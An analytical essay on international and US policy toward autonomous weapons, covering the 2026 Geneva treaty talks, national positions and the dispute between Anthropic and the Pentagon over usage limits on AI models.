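Russia has long argued in Geneva that existing humanitarian law is sufficient to govern autonomous weapons. Its weapons are better evidence of what it allows than its statements are. The drones that hit Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 probably chose their own targets, and later versions of the V2U may well do so too. If so, Russia already delegates more to machines than the United States has approved in any public rule.

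Ukraine's defence ministry says that a human decides whether to use AI guidance. When a drone homes in on a tank its pilot picked, a human has chosen the target. The safeguard would be much weaker for a drone that searches an area for targets, because a person could meet the ministry's condition just by launching it. Some Ukrainian firms are openly developing such drones, and the ministry's statement doesn't rule them out.

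In 2018 China supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them more narrowly than campaigners do. The paper it submitted to the Geneva talks that year listed five features of such a weapon, including that nobody can stop it once it has started and that it can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A sentry robot with an off switch has neither feature, so the ban would not cover it, although the same robot would need two rounds of senior approval in the United States.

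Britain's 2022 policy on military AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Live supervision can satisfy this requirement, and so can setting the weapon's limits in advance, as when an officer draws a rectangle on a map and tells a robot to attack soldiers inside it. Whether such limits are enough depends on the context, so the British standard is about as flexible as the American one.

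### Two more years in Geneva

The treaty talks had produced a common description of autonomous weapons by September 2026, when the expert group adopted its report. The next month, in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, 163 of the UN's 193 members voted for negotiations on an instrument. But such resolutions don't oblige anyone to negotiate, and the vote didn't bind the members of the weapons convention, who decide by consensus in Geneva.

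The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the convention's review conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives an expert group two years to draft an instrument and recommend its legal status. Nearly 100 of the 128 member states wanted a legally binding treaty soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. Russian objections to the rules of procedure led to the cancellation of several meetings that week.

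The numbers in reports on these talks measure support for different demands, and the weaker demands have more support. About 30 countries have called for a complete ban on autonomous weapons, nearly 100 pushed for a binding treaty at the conference, and 163 voted in New York for negotiations. The New York vote does not show that all 163 want to outlaw these weapons.

People involved in the talks disagree about whether the result was a success. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" and told reporters that the way to a binding instrument remained open, according to Anews. But the secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, and Human Rights Watch accused the conference of putting the problem off.

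The Red Cross wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that directly target people or whose effects nobody can predict, and restricts all others. Its proposal would ban the sentry robot but allow the drone that searches for tanks, under limits. Like the American directive, it treats machines that select people as a special case, but it would ban them, while the United States refers them to a committee for review.

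Opponents of a ban base their case partly on accuracy. In another 2018 paper, the US government argued that automatic identification and selection of targets can let weapons hit military objectives more precisely and with less danger to civilians. American officials have also warned that the United States may have to develop such weapons if its competitors do. If they did, a ban would put the countries that obeyed it at a disadvantage, especially since cheating would be hard to detect.

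Supporters of a treaty can answer that a government can benefit from accuracy without keeping every option open. A drone that guides itself to a target its pilot has picked is already more accurate than one flown by hand, and the treaty proposed by the Red Cross wouldn't restrict it. The worry about rivals is harder to answer, but it applies to most arms treaties, and states have still concluded many.

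A binding protocol to the convention would apply only to the states that accepted it, so the United States or Russia could let others agree to it and stay out. They still have reason to block it, because a treaty that most countries have joined puts pressure on those outside it, including through allies who must follow it. Frustrated majorities have left such talks before, and willing states negotiated bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and Israel joined neither. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated this way could be stricter than anything the Geneva talks are likely to produce by 2028, but it would probably leave out the countries whose armies are most able to build the weapons.

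### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies can also limit what armies do with software, at least in principle. In January 2026 the Pentagon decided to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was willing to change some of its terms but refused to allow mass surveillance within the United States or fully autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls the Pentagon's actions in February and March unprecedented coercion of a prominent American technology firm.

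Anthropic's main stated reason, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued, was that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to power autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes him as accepting that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". Unlike the argument from dignity, this objection would no longer apply if the models became reliable enough. The company has also maintained that humans should make the final decision to use force. That position seems more like a principle, but it may rest on the same doubts about reliability.

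The Pentagon's reasons concern who gets to decide. Its official told NOTUS that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command. Trump's memorandum adds that no company should be able to disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. Both points have merit, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and a unit whose planning software stopped working during a battle would be in serious trouble.

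However, if a supplier refuses a use before signing a contract, the Pentagon can buy from someone else, as it could if a lorry manufacturer declined to build tanks. The refusal does not switch anything off. "Any lawful use" also permits a lot in this area because American policy does not ban autonomous weapons, so Anthropic was asking for a stricter limit than the government's own.

If the Pentagon's AI never selects or strikes targets autonomously, Anthropic's condition would not have restricted anything the Pentagon was doing at the time. The Pentagon's refusal to accept it therefore suggests that it wants to keep the option for later, although it may also have objected to letting any company set conditions of any kind.

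So far the Pentagon has largely prevailed. By the start of October 2026 an appeals court had upheld its blacklisting of Anthropic, according to a headline beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). A ruling on the government's power to exclude a supplier wouldn't settle whether Amodei was right about reliability. The June memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though exceptions can last up to a year. Crowell & Moring interpreted this as targeting firms that want to limit how the government uses their products.

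Other laboratories had loosened their published rules before the dispute. OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy in January 2024 but kept a rule against using its services to develop weapons. Google withdrew a promise not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. However, published rules do not reliably show what military contracts allow, because a company can negotiate different terms with a government customer.

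### What a usage policy can reach

Despite Anthropic's refusal, Claude could still be used for much military work. According to NOTUS, it helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American war against Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. People presumably approved the attacks, perhaps many working in parallel, so this use would have been compatible with a ban on fully autonomous weapons. As with Lavender, the question is how much time each person had to check the software's proposals.

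The weapons closest to full autonomy don't depend on companies like Anthropic. The Congressional Research Service notes that no frontier model is publicly known to run inside an autonomous weapon. The Zaporizhzhia drones and the V2U, for example, run on computers that anyone can buy. A drone has to recognise a vehicle in a fraction of a second without a radio link, and a large language model in a distant data centre is unsuited to that task.

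Usage limits matter more for planning and for directing many machines at once, as in Scout AI's demonstration. A company that runs the AI model on its own servers can watch for forbidden uses and cut off the customer, but it can't do either once an army runs a copy on its own computers. The June memorandum tells agencies to adapt open-source AI as well as commercial products, and a developer can't recall a model it has published.
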